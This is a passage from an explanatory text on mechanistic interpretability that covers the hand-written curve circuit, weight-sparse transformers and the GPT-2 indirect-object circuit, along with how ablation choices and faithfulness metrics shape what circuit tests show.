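In his 2020 talk, Olah presented what he called a clean-room reimplementation of the circuit. The term comes from software, where programmers write a new version of a program without having seen the original code. A small Python program set all the weights in Olah's version, which covered hundreds of neurons over five layers, building up to the curve detectors. He avoided looking at the model while he first wrote the program, which made it harder to copy a solution he did not understand. The separation was only partial because, although the individual weights were new, he had learned the algorithm by studying the original ones.

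In January 2021 the team published a full account, *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021). They showed artificial curves with a range of radii and orientations to both the natural and the hand-written detectors, and found that the hand-written ones approximated the natural ones. For a five-layer circuit, this is much better evidence than a plausible reading of each layer separately. If the explanation of lines or early curves had been badly wrong, the neurons in the circuit's last layer would probably not have responded like curve detectors at all.

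The copy was also most likely to succeed on drawn curves, since the programmer wrote it to detect curves. Photographs contain texture, colour and clutter as well, any of which could affect the natural neurons through the small weights that nobody had explained.

### Putting the copy into the network

A harder test is to replace the real neurons with the hand-written ones and measure how well the whole network still classifies images. In the team's preliminary experiment, setting the curve neurons to zero reduced the network's accuracy by 3.3 per cent, and substituting the hand-written neurons recovered half of that loss.

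Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, discussed the result in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*. He thought the right standard was to understand part of a network well enough to replace it without making the network worse. He argued that meeting it would be stronger evidence than anything else then known about neural networks, but he was much less impressed by the result's numbers.

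He worried first that the sample was so small that the gain could be noise. He doubted that noise explained the whole effect, but thought the true size could be very different from the measured one. Suppose, for example, that the experiment used 1,000 images and the substitution changed the network's answer from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, on 5 per cent of them. Chance alone would typically move the measured accuracy by about 0.7 percentage points. If the 3.3 per cent loss is in percentage points, the copy recovered about 1.65 points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to most of the loss.

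Recovering half of the lost performance is also weak evidence. The network was never trained with its curve neurons stuck at zero, and Christiano suspected that zeroing them might do more damage than retraining the network without them. If so, even crude replacements, with activations of roughly the right size and frequency, might recover half of the lost performance without detecting curves well. Matching or beating the original would be much stronger evidence, and he considered it achievable.

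He thought the team could have got much cleaner results by working for longer. The copy, for instance, worked in grayscale, although the original detectors receive colour. He also suggested relaxing two of the rules. The team had kept the original architecture and set individual weights, but any efficient function of the earlier neurons would be nearly as good a replacement. Researchers could also study the original model instead of staying away from it, find where the copy diverges, correct the copy, and repeat. This gives up some of the clean room's protection. After enough corrections, the copy may match because someone has fitted it to the original, so its author has to decide whether they still understand it. Testing the final copy on images not used for the corrections would help them judge.

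Curves may also be an unusually easy case. Their symmetry let one rule produce a whole family of neurons, and Christiano expected that replacing a single random neuron in an image model could be much harder. The ten neurons may not do all of InceptionV1's curve detection, either. Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to the same five layers and found that some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable help represent interpretable features. The features she recovered included single curves. Zeroing the ten neurons would leave any curve information elsewhere intact, so the 3.3 per cent probably understates how much the network relies on curves.

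If a better copy recovered the entire loss, it would show that the algorithm is sufficient, supplying everything the rest of the network needs from those neurons on the images tested, but the original neurons might still work differently. For example, a circuit that chooses the closing quotation mark in a line of code could use either of two algorithms. One copies the mark that opened the string. The other closes with a double mark if any double mark has appeared so far. The two always agree on lines with one string and no other quotation marks, so either could replace the other there without loss. They disagree when a string opens with a single mark and contains a double one. If the test inputs include no such line, researchers can't use replacement to determine which algorithm the network uses. The same limit applies to symbolic programs that researchers install in place of parts of a transformer.

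### Training a network whose circuits are small

The curve circuit took years of work, and most networks have no comparable symmetry to exploit. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained new language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so that the circuit for a simple task would be small enough to read completely.

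Training begins with a dense model, in which almost every weight can be non-zero. After each update, the procedure keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the others to zero, keeping fewer as training goes on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is non-zero. The researchers also limited activations to about one non-zero value in four. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few channels (single entries) of the residual stream, which makes it harder to spread one concept over many neurons and channels.

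The models learned from Python code, and the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it. They gave every node, such as a neuron or an attention channel, an on-off switch, then optimised the switches to keep both the number of active nodes and the error on the task low. They fixed each switched-off node at its average activation over the training text. The search stopped at a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86 per cent for the right token.

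One of the tasks is the choice of closing quotation mark. The circuit has two steps.

1. The first MLP layer processes the token that opens the string. It writes to one channel that is positive for both kinds of quotation mark (the "quote detector") and to another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones (the "quote type classifier").
2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the quote detector as its key and the type classifier as its value. Its query at the last token is a positive constant, so it attends to the opening mark, copies the type to the current position and raises the score of the matching closing mark.

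Suppose, using invented numbers, that the attention score is 6 at the opening mark and 0 at each of ten other tokens. The softmax gives the opening mark a weight of $e^6/(e^6+10) \approx 0.98$. If the classifier is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head's output is about +0.98 or −0.98, and its sign determines the answer.

The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where an edge is a single non-zero weight. Its two MLP neurons and two attention channels have only 41 edges to the rest of the model, so a researcher can inspect those too. A dense model would have thousands of such connections, any of which could matter. The problem with chained readings remains in principle, but this chain is short and few hidden paths could contradict the reading. Gao and colleagues also tested their descriptions of the nodes by changing activations by hand. Only some of the nodes kept exactly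 one meaning across the whole training text.

The researchers used a second circuit to predict the model's mistakes. This circuit decides whether a list in Python needs one closing bracket or two. It marks each opening bracket, and an attention head averages these marks over all the tokens so far. A second head acts as a threshold, and if the average is high enough, the model closes two brackets. Suppose the threshold is 0.2. After eight tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.125 and a nested list with two has 0.25, so the model gets both right. After 16 tokens, the nested list's average has fallen to 0.125, so a circuit that works this way would wrongly close only one bracket.

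As the account predicts, the full, unpruned model failed on long nested lists, and its errors followed the strength of the averaged signal. An unmatched opening bracket in a code comment before a flat list also made it close two brackets, as predicted. These failures support the account in a way that a working copy of the circuit cannot, because an algorithm that counted brackets exactly would have done equally well on ordinary lists but would not have failed on long ones. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of comparable ability, which suggests that they rely on something similar.

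The bracket circuit is harder to isolate than the quotation-mark circuit. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and the description leaves out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have 1,217 edges. The researchers also removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. They are "reasonably confident" in their account, but doubt that anyone could easily trace the circuit without examples of the task. A third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, was only partly interpretable. The researchers chose all three circuits because they seemed simple, and spent about a day on each, so these results are weak evidence of how readable the circuits for the other 17 tasks are.

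Over the 20 tasks, pruning both models with the same method produced circuits about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense model with a similar loss on its training text. Removing only the small circuit from the sparse model badly impaired performance, so the circuit's parts are needed as well as sufficient.

Sparsity makes a model of a given size less capable. Widening the model while holding the number of non-zero weights constant improves both capability and interpretability. But a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense one of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability. They do not expect sparse models to match the most capable systems.

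To try to connect sparse models to existing dense ones, the researchers also trained a sparse model alongside "bridges", simple maps that translate its activations into those of a dense model and back. They then gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark and used a bridge to alter its activations as if the mark had been single. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. A similar edit for a different task had a weaker effect. These edits show that the two models share some usable information about quotation marks, but they don't show that both models compute it in the same way.

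### How faithful the small circuits are

A circuit cut out of a network keeps the network's own parts and weights, which is an advantage over a circuit written by hand. The conclusions it supports depend on what we do to the parts outside it. If freezing a neuron at its average leaves performance intact, performance on the task doesn't depend on how the neuron varies between inputs, though it may still depend on the constant.

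Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this test is imperfect. They say that full confidence in their circuits would require a variant of causal scrubbing, which tests the claimed meaning of each part. The result with averages doesn't rule out that a node inside the circuit carries more information than its label describes.

Leo Gao defends the choice in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a personal essay. Earlier work often took averages over the task's inputs, whereas his team took them over the entire training text, which he considers a slightly stronger test. In the quotation-mark task, for example, every input contains an open string. An average over those inputs can preserve the fact that a string is open, so the circuit would receive that information without having to compute it. An average over all kinds of Python code would contain much less of that information.

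His other reason is that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures researchers can think of, so those measures can't show whether one method is better than another. He therefore wants the field to use weaker measures for now and strengthen them as methods improve. This is a good reason to use mean ablation for comparing methods but not for trusting a particular circuit, and Gao doesn't claim otherwise.

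### Reading circuits from the weights of a transcoder

Training a new sparse network doesn't help someone who has to check an existing one. They may instead be able to train a transcoder, a wider but sparsely active stand-in for the network's MLP layers, and read the circuit from the transcoder's weights. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, did this for vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. They studied CLIP, trained on images with captions; DINO, trained on images without labels; and an ordinary classifier trained on labelled images.

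Each feature in their transcoder has one vector that determines when it becomes active and others that determine what it adds to later layers. The raw weight from a feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ measures how well what $s$ writes matches what $t$ reads:

$$w_{s \to t} = \Big\langle \sum_{l} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{s,l},\; W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle$$

where the sum runs over the layers between the two features. Nothing in this formula depends on the input, so in principle it gives one graph for all images. In practice, many features share the residual stream and interfere with one another, and two features that are almost never active together can have a large raw weight between them. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply each raw weight by the fraction of cases in which both features are active. A raw weight of 5 between features that are active together once in a thousand cases becomes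 0.005, while a weight of 0.5 between features that are active together in a fifth of cases becomes 0.1. This makes the graph more useful, but it no longer comes from the weights alone. It also describes the images used for the counting, and a connection that matters only on rare images may drop out.

To check the graphs, Chen and colleagues took 50 random categories from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For each category, they replaced each of the ten highest-weighted concepts with its average and measured how often the model still classified the images correctly. They compared this with removing random concepts, and with ranking concepts by raw weight or by joint activity alone.

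| Model | Nothing removed | Random concepts | Top ten by raw weight | Top ten by joint activity | Top ten by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The combined ranking picks out concepts that matter, especially in CLIP. The comparison with joint activity shows that the graph does more than list whatever is usually active in pictures of a category. Raw weights alone did much worse than the combination, so much of the success depends on the data. Removing random concepts from CLIP raised its accuracy by six points, which is a reason not to rely on the smaller differences, such as DINO's.

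The experiment removes concepts but does not test the connections between them, so a graph that listed the right concepts but connected them wrongly could pass. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs do not fully capture causal relations and that transcoders reflect attention only indirectly. They also used the graphs to look for shortcuts, and found that the ordinary classifier associates graffiti with freight cars and bird feeders with hummingbirds. Earlier research had reported the same two associations. This is independent support for the graphs, but it covers only two cases. For now, the method gives a broad map of a model that people already use, but the evidence for any one path is much weaker than the evidence for the quotation-mark circuit.

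### The case for small models that people fully understand

Gao argues that the more rigorous option is worth pursuing even if it never scales directly to the largest models. He compares understanding a mechanism to using a debugger. A programmer who only prints values gets a few clues at a time and can be misled by them, while a debugger reveals many wrong assumptions at once. He also expects future AI systems to differ a lot from current ones, and thinks people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

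His nearer goal is a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018. Studying it might reveal patterns that recur in other networks and show how to build an interpretable GPT-2. To show progress, he compares his team's work with a well-known circuit from 2022, which contained more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each and left the MLP layers unexplained. His team now explains behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He concedes that the comparison is awkward because the earlier researchers had to explain an existing model. He also concedes that random neurons and connections in his sparse models are much less interpretable than those in the published circuits.

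Christiano had reached a similar view in 2021. He wrote that the field lacked good explanations of anything beyond low-level vision, so it was too early to worry about methods that scale, and that people could probably automate the work once they knew how to do it well. He feared that moving to larger models too early would make the field's progress look better than it was, because the most interpretable parts of a model get easier to understand as the model grows, while the least interpretable parts get harder.

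A commenter on Gao's essay objects that no one can fully understand a capable model, because it absorbs more detail from the world than a person can hold in mind. Even answering a single question about the model with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in it overturns the answer. The commenter had once hoped that good informal arguments would be enough, but became less optimistic because of self-repair and attention heads that work against the correct answer. If a circuit's main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the model, a person can go through them one by one, but the bracket circuit already has about 1,500, counting the parts that its description leaves out.

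## Removing and swapping parts of a circuit

When a circuit has too many connections to read one by one, researchers can still test it by switching parts off, or giving them the values they would have on another input, and seeing how this affects the model's answer. This is the most common kind of circuit test. The standard example is the 2022 circuit that Gao compared with his team's work, which is in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads.

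Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, wanted to explain how the model continues a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The likeliest mistake is "John", the subject. The researchers generated test sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. They scored answers with logits, the numbers a model assigns to every possible next token before a softmax turns them into probabilities. The logit difference on a sentence $x$ is

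$$d(x) = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Mary} \mid x) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{John} \mid x)$$

with other names substituted as needed. It is zero when the model finds the two names equally likely. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences and preferred the right name in 99.3 per cent of them. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

### Ways to take a part out

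Later parts of a network need some number from each earlier part, so an ablation has to replace the activation $a(x)$ with another value $\tilde{a}$. The usual choices are

$$\text{zero: } \tilde{a} = 0, \qquad \text{mean: } \tilde{a} = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}[a(x')], \qquad \text{resample: } \tilde{a} = a(x')$$

where $D$ is a reference set of inputs and $x'$ is one of them, often a slightly altered version of $x$. Activation patching is the general operation of giving a component the activation it has on a chosen other input. Resample ablation is activation patching that takes information away. Patching can also run the other way: the model processes the altered sentence, and the researcher restores activations from the original to see which ones bring back the right answer.

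These choices remove different information. Suppose a head's output is $5 + s$, where the constant 5 signals that a name comes next and $s$ is +1 for one name and −1 for the other. Zero ablation removes both pieces of information. Mean ablation leaves 5, which removes only the identity of the name. Resample ablation leaves 4 or 6, which may point to the wrong name. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists two more options, adding random noise to the encoded input and using the constant that damages the model's predictions least.

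Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on a head's average output, so they replaced outputs with their means instead. They computed these means over sentences from the same templates but with three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Simon gave a drink to". Means over the ordinary test sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which the task depends on.

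Ablating a head affects everything after it, so it doesn't reveal which later component used the head's output. To isolate one route, from a head $h$ to a receiver $r$, the same researchers introduced path patching:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on an altered one, and save all the activations.
2. Run it on the original again with $h$ set to its value from the altered sentence and every other attention head fixed at its original value. Save what $r$ would now compute or receive.
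3. Run it on the original once more, changing only $r$ to the saved value and letting everything after $r$ respond. The change in logit difference measures the importance of the route.

The receiver can be another head's query, key or value, or the final state of the residual stream. In the last case, path patching measures the head's direct effect on the answer.

### How GPT-2 small picks the name

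The researchers worked backwards from the output. Using path patching, they found that only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect on the logit difference. Three of these heads raised it. The three attended mostly to the correct name, and the more they attended to a name, the more they raised its score. To test whether these heads copy names in general, the researchers passed the encodings of many names through each head's value and output matrices. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The researchers then looked for the heads that influence these heads' queries, then for the heads that influence those heads, and so on back towards the input.

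In the order in which it acts, the circuit they found works like this:

1. Two previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went".
2. At the second "John", three duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", and four induction heads attend to "went". Both groups signal that the name is a repeat, and where it occurred before.
3. At the final word, "to", four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and copy this signal into the stream.
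4. Three name-mover heads, also at "to", use the signal in their queries. It steers their attention away from "John", so they attend to "Mary" and raise its score.

Two negative name movers work against this by lowering the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. Eight more heads do little until the name movers are removed. In total, the circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

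The circuit leaves out the MLP layers, which stayed intact in all the tests of its heads. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of these layers together brought the logit difference down to −1.1, which favours the wrong name. The 26 heads therefore explain how names and signals move between positions, but they can't do the task without the MLP layers' computation, which nobody has explained.

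### When other parts take over

Wang and colleagues expected the model to fail when they ablated all three name movers at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads started copying the name, and the researchers called eight of them backup name movers. The two negative heads also pushed less against the right answer, and one began to push towards it.

A network with two neurons shows how self-repair can hide a part's importance. Let

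$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - a), \qquad y = a + b$$

At $x = 2$, $a$ is 2, $b$ is 0 and the output is 2. If we set $a$ to 0, $b$ becomes 2 and the output is still 2. Ablating $b$ alone also leaves the output at 2, because $b$ was already 0. Single ablations would lead us to conclude that neither neuron matters, yet removing both reduces the output to 0. We can measure what $a$ contributes with path patching. If we remove $a$ while holding $b$ at its original value of 0, the output falls from 2 to 0. The direct effect of $a$ is therefore 2, while its total effect, which includes the response of later parts, is 0.

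In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of effect in a Google DeepMind language model with 7 billion parameters. Their prompts called for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they calculated how much its output directly raised the logit of the model's preferred next token, then measured how much that logit changed after a resample ablation of the layer. For most prompts and layers, the ablation had a smaller effect than the direct one, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation also deprives later layers of information.

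In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer, and late MLP layers lowered the preferred token's score less than before. These changes only partly compensated for the ablation. McGrath and colleagues call these individual examples "largely anecdotal", but the mismatch between the two measures was widespread.

Wang's team had suspected that backup heads arise from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. The DeepMind model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a related pattern in unablated models. In five of seven families of language models, each layer tended to write a vector that partly reversed the previous layer's contribution,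 adjusting the strength of the reversal to the size of that contribution. Ablating a layer in such a model would probably weaken the correction too, so the output would change less than the layer's own contribution suggests. GPT-2 does not show this pattern, so its backup heads need some other explanation.

A small drop in performance after ablating a part is poor evidence that the part is unimportant. A large drop is better evidence that the model depends on the part, unless the replacement value itself caused the damage.

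### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To judge a whole circuit $C$, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every attention head outside it and recorded the average logit difference, $F(C)$. With $M$ for the full model, their criteria are

$$\text{faithfulness: } |F(M) - F(C)| \text{ is small}$$

$$\text{completeness: } |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ is small for every } K \subseteq C$$

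$$\text{minimality: for every } v \in C \text{ some } K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\} \text{ makes } |F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \text{ large}$$

where $C \setminus K$ means the circuit with the parts in $K$ removed.

The circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.46, which is 13 per cent of the full model's score of 3.56, so it is often said to recover 87 per cent of the model's performance. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative heads, had a gap of only 0.1. Judged by faithfulness alone, the smaller circuit is better, even though it omits heads that the model can fall back on.

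Completeness addresses this problem. In the two-neuron network, the circuit $\{a\}$ is perfectly faithful, because its output at $x = 2$ is the same as the full network's. But if $a$ is removed from both, the circuit outputs 0 and the full network outputs 2, so the circuit is missing something. Whether $b$ should be included is partly a matter of definition, since it is never active in the intact network. $a$ is enough to explain how the network normally produces its answer, but predicting what happens after $a$ fails requires $b$.

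Testing completeness fully would mean trying every subset of the circuit, and 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues sampled some at random and also removed whole classes of heads. The 26-head circuit did well on both tests, while the smaller circuit did badly. They then ran a stricter test, searching for the worst subsets by repeatedly adding whichever of ten randomly chosen parts widened the gap most. The search found gaps of up to 3.09 in the 26-head circuit, nearly as large as the model's whole logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete by this test. Gaps in the smaller circuit were similarly large. The worst subsets mixed heads from several classes, so it was hard to tell from them what was missing.

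The minimality test removes other parts of the circuit first because backups would otherwise make necessary heads look useless. For example, with three of the four S-inhibition heads removed, the circuit's logit difference is 1.01. Removing the fourth, head 10 in layer 8, lowers it to 0.24, a drop of about 22 per cent of the full model's score. All 26 heads had an effect of at least 1 per cent, though the weakest barely reached it. This standard is lenient because the researcher may choose, for each head, the set $K$ of other parts to remove that gives that head the largest effect.

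### How much the score depends on the test

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examines how much the 87 per cent figure depends on the experimenters' choices. It identifies six: how finely to divide the model; whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths; what value to substitute; which token positions to intervene on; whether to remove information or restore it; and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. Seven earlier studies each used a different combination.

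They recalculated the same circuit's score as the percentage of the model's logit difference that the circuit recovers. One change was to ablate edges instead of nodes. Ablating a node changes its output to every later component, while ablating an edge changes its output to only one. Wang's team had described their circuit in terms of edges but tested it by ablating nodes.

| Change to the test | Effect on the percentage recovered |
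|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher |
| Resample instead of mean ablation | Lower, though for edges the difference could be chance |
| Ablate at every position, ignoring those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Use more reference sentences for the mean | Higher |
| Use only sentences that name the subject first | Higher than for those that name it second |
| Average the percentages instead of the logit differences | Much higher |

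Some versions of the test gave scores below zero, meaning that the circuit ranked the wrong name above the right one. The version that best matches the original hypothesis ablates edges at the positions the circuit specifies, and its median score was well above 100 per cent. A circuit can score above 100 per cent if the ablation removes parts of the model that work against the right answer.

The order of averaging can change the result substantially. Suppose the model's logit differences on three sentences are 4, 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3, 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 86 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence gives 75, 75 and 1,000, which average 383 per cent. The third sentence dominates this average because the model was nearly undecided on it, which makes the divisor small.

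Averages also hide variation between sentences. A circuit that recovers 150 per cent on half the sentences and 24 per cent on the other half averages 87 per cent, but it doesn't reproduce the model on any of them. Miller and colleagues found a wide spread in the actual circuit, with recovery on a few sentences reaching tens of thousands of per cent. They recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

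They do not conclude that one method is right. In a small transformer whose program they knew, one connection carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Resample ablation replaced this information with an identical copy, so the connection seemed unnecessary. Zero ablation destroyed the information, which showed that the model needed it. Both results are correct, because resample ablation tests whether the model needs the information that varies between inputs, while zero ablation tests whether it needs the connection at all. Similarly, zero ablation suits someone who wants the circuit for Mary and John to include the decision to output a name at all, while mean ablation suits someone who takes that decision for granted.

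Some findings hold across ablation methods. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples in its prompt to give sums that were one too high. When the researchers ablated the heads they had identified, the model never added the extra one and got every ordinary sum right, whether they used zero ablation, mean ablation or a method tailored to each input.

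For small circuits, the choice of replacement values can change the result drastically. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which further trains models to concentrate a behaviour in fewer connections, evaluates its circuits by resample ablation. Under mean ablation, two of its circuits for completing the documentation of Python functions scored zero, while a third scored 0.92. Circuits in the original models were similarly sensitive when the test replaced a comparable share of the connections, and those that withstood other kinds of ablation generally kept most of the model. A small circuit is easier for a person to understand, but testing it means replacing more of the network, so the replacement values have more influence on the result.

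We can't say in general which ablation is stricter. Miller found that resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation on the indirect-object circuit. Gao and colleagues found good scores much easier to get with activation patching, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying, and mean ablation gave much more complete ones. The results may differ partly because Gao and colleagues took their averages from the whole training text, whereas Miller used sentences that closely resembled the test sentences, so those averages preserved more of the context.

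Researchers have also kept changing the formulas. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) subtracts the relative gap from 100 per cent, so a circuit that recovers 113 per cent of the model's performance scores 87, the same as one that recovers 87 per cent. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) follows earlier work in subtracting the score of an empty circuit, $F(\emptyset)$, in which everything is at its average:

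$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{F(C) - F(\emptyset)}{F(M) - F(\emptyset)}$$

A circuit's accuracy can be compared with the full model's by subtracting the accuracy of an empty circuit from both, then dividing the first result by the second. The subtraction keeps lucky guesses from inflating the circuit's score. Suppose a model answers 95 per cent of two-choice questions correctly, a circuit answers 60 per cent and an empty circuit answers 50 per cent. Without the subtraction, the circuit scores 63 per cent. With it, the score is only 22 per cent.

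The same work uses "completeness" for a different test, in which removing the whole circuit should do as much damage as removing the whole model. This test requires one ablation instead of millions, but it could easily miss backup heads. For example, removing the 13-head circuit from GPT-2 small would also remove the S-inhibition heads, so any remaining backups would have little information about which name to copy. The model would probably fail, and the circuit would look complete even if it omitted backup heads.

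There is still no standard test for circuits. Barez and colleagues list evaluation and benchmarking among the field's open problems and propose a framework of their own. Two faithfulness scores can't be compared unless both studies report what they replaced, what they replaced it with, and how they averaged the results.

### Comparing a circuit with chance

A score of 87 per cent is also hard to interpret without knowing what an arbitrary set of connections would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the criteria into statistical tests. Each test starts from a null hypothesis, which the researcher keeps unless the data would be very unlikely if it were true. Three strict tests take as their null hypothesis that the circuit is as good as an ideal one:

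- Equivalence. On a random input, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to score higher. The researchers allowed the circuit's share to lie anywhere between 40 and 60 per cent.

- Independence. Once someone removes the circuit, the performance of what is left has no statistical relation to the performance of the full model.

- Minimality. Removing any one of the circuit's edges changes its output more than removing an irrelevant edge does, in over 90 per cent of comparisons. For the irrelevant edges, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those.

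They applied the tests to six published circuits. Two came from small transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known. The others were an induction circuit, the indirect-object circuit, a "greater-than" circuit that completes a range of years with a later year, and a docstring circuit that predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

| Circuit | Inputs on which the circuit beats the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
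|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Identical performance | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Indirect object | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

The docstring entry is unclear because the main results list the circuit as minimal, but according to an appendix, fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from irrelevant ones.

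The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model, not by how much. It would therefore fail a circuit that scored slightly below the model on every input, but pass one that scored far above it on half the inputs and far below it on the rest. A circuit also passes when the data don't rule out the ideal, so too little data could produce a pass. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests would miss a real defect.

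The minimality failures are easier to interpret. Removing about 20 per cent of the edges in the indirect-object circuit, or around half of those in the greater-than circuit, had little effect on faithfulness. This is consistent with Wang's finding that all 26 heads have some effect, because Wang tested heads rather than edges and allowed other parts to be removed first.

Two looser tests assume that a circuit fails unless the evidence shows otherwise. In one, the null hypothesis is that the circuit beats fewer than 90 per cent of random circuits on faithfulness. The researchers assembled these random circuits from random paths between the model's input and output. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits beat random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's edges, and the other two beat random circuits containing 30 per cent. The published circuits are therefore far from ideal,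 but they clearly capture some of the model's real structure.

The other looser test asks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one of the same size. All four discovered circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model, but the docstring circuit failed when they came from the whole model. With resample ablation, removing the entire model did less damage than removing just the indirect-object or greater-than circuit. This may be because replacing every activation gives a consistent run on the altered sentence, whereas replacing only the circuit's activations mixes two sentences. The effect disappeared with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues warn against judging a circuit only by the damage its removal does.

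Some evaluations now include random baselines. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets with the same number of edges, and every circuit ranks above all 100. This is a useful minimum requirement, but it is easy to meet. A small random set of edges is unlikely to connect the relevant parts of a model, so even a circuit with serious gaps can outperform it.

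### Parts that matter and what they compute

People use ablation to support two different claims: that certain parts matter for a behaviour, and that those parts compute what the researcher says they do. The formulas for faithfulness, completeness and minimality test almost only the first claim, because they use sets of parts and measurements of the output, but no descriptions of what the parts do. If Wang's team had swapped the descriptions of the duplicate-token heads and the name movers, the circuit would still have recovered 87 per cent.

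The induction heads show how easily the second claim can be wrong. Researchers already knew that such heads help models continue repeated text, but in this circuit later heads use their output mainly as a pointer to where the subject's name first appeared. Ablation shows that the induction heads matter for choosing between Mary and John, and someone who stopped there might have assumed that they were continuing repeated text here too.

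Wang and colleagues established this by patching with sentences that changed one thing at a time. Swapping the first two names, to give "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", changes the position of the first "John" but leaves the repeated name the same. When the researchers patched the S-inhibition heads' outputs from such sentences into the original run, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now favoured the wrong name. When they used sentences with different names in the same pattern, it fell only to 2.45. Over six combinations, the results roughly followed

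$$d \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

where $S_{\text{pos}}$ is +1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is +1, 0 or −1 if the information about the name is correct, unrelated or reversed. Position therefore matters more than the name itself. Patching the induction and duplicate-token heads in the same way had nearly as large an effect for position and almost none for the name, which suggests that the position signal starts there.

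This is much better evidence of what the heads carry than a drop in performance, because the researchers chose the altered sentences to distinguish between two hypotheses. They still couldn't say exactly how the heads encode position. They also skipped some checks for lack of time, including whether the weights of the duplicate-token heads compare tokens for a match.

The researchers also used their account of the circuit to find a way to fool the model. If the model finds the answer by looking for the name that occurs only once, repeating that name should confuse it. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, the model wrongly preferred "John" 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the added sentence was about John instead, the error rate was only 0.4 per cent, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. The result fits the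 claim that the model detects duplicates, but many algorithms that look for repeated names would make the same mistake, and the researchers concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

The patching experiments tested the labels of a few groups of heads on a few kinds of altered sentence. Causal scrubbing is stricter because it tests the label of every part in the circuit at once.

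## Testing the claimed meaning of every step

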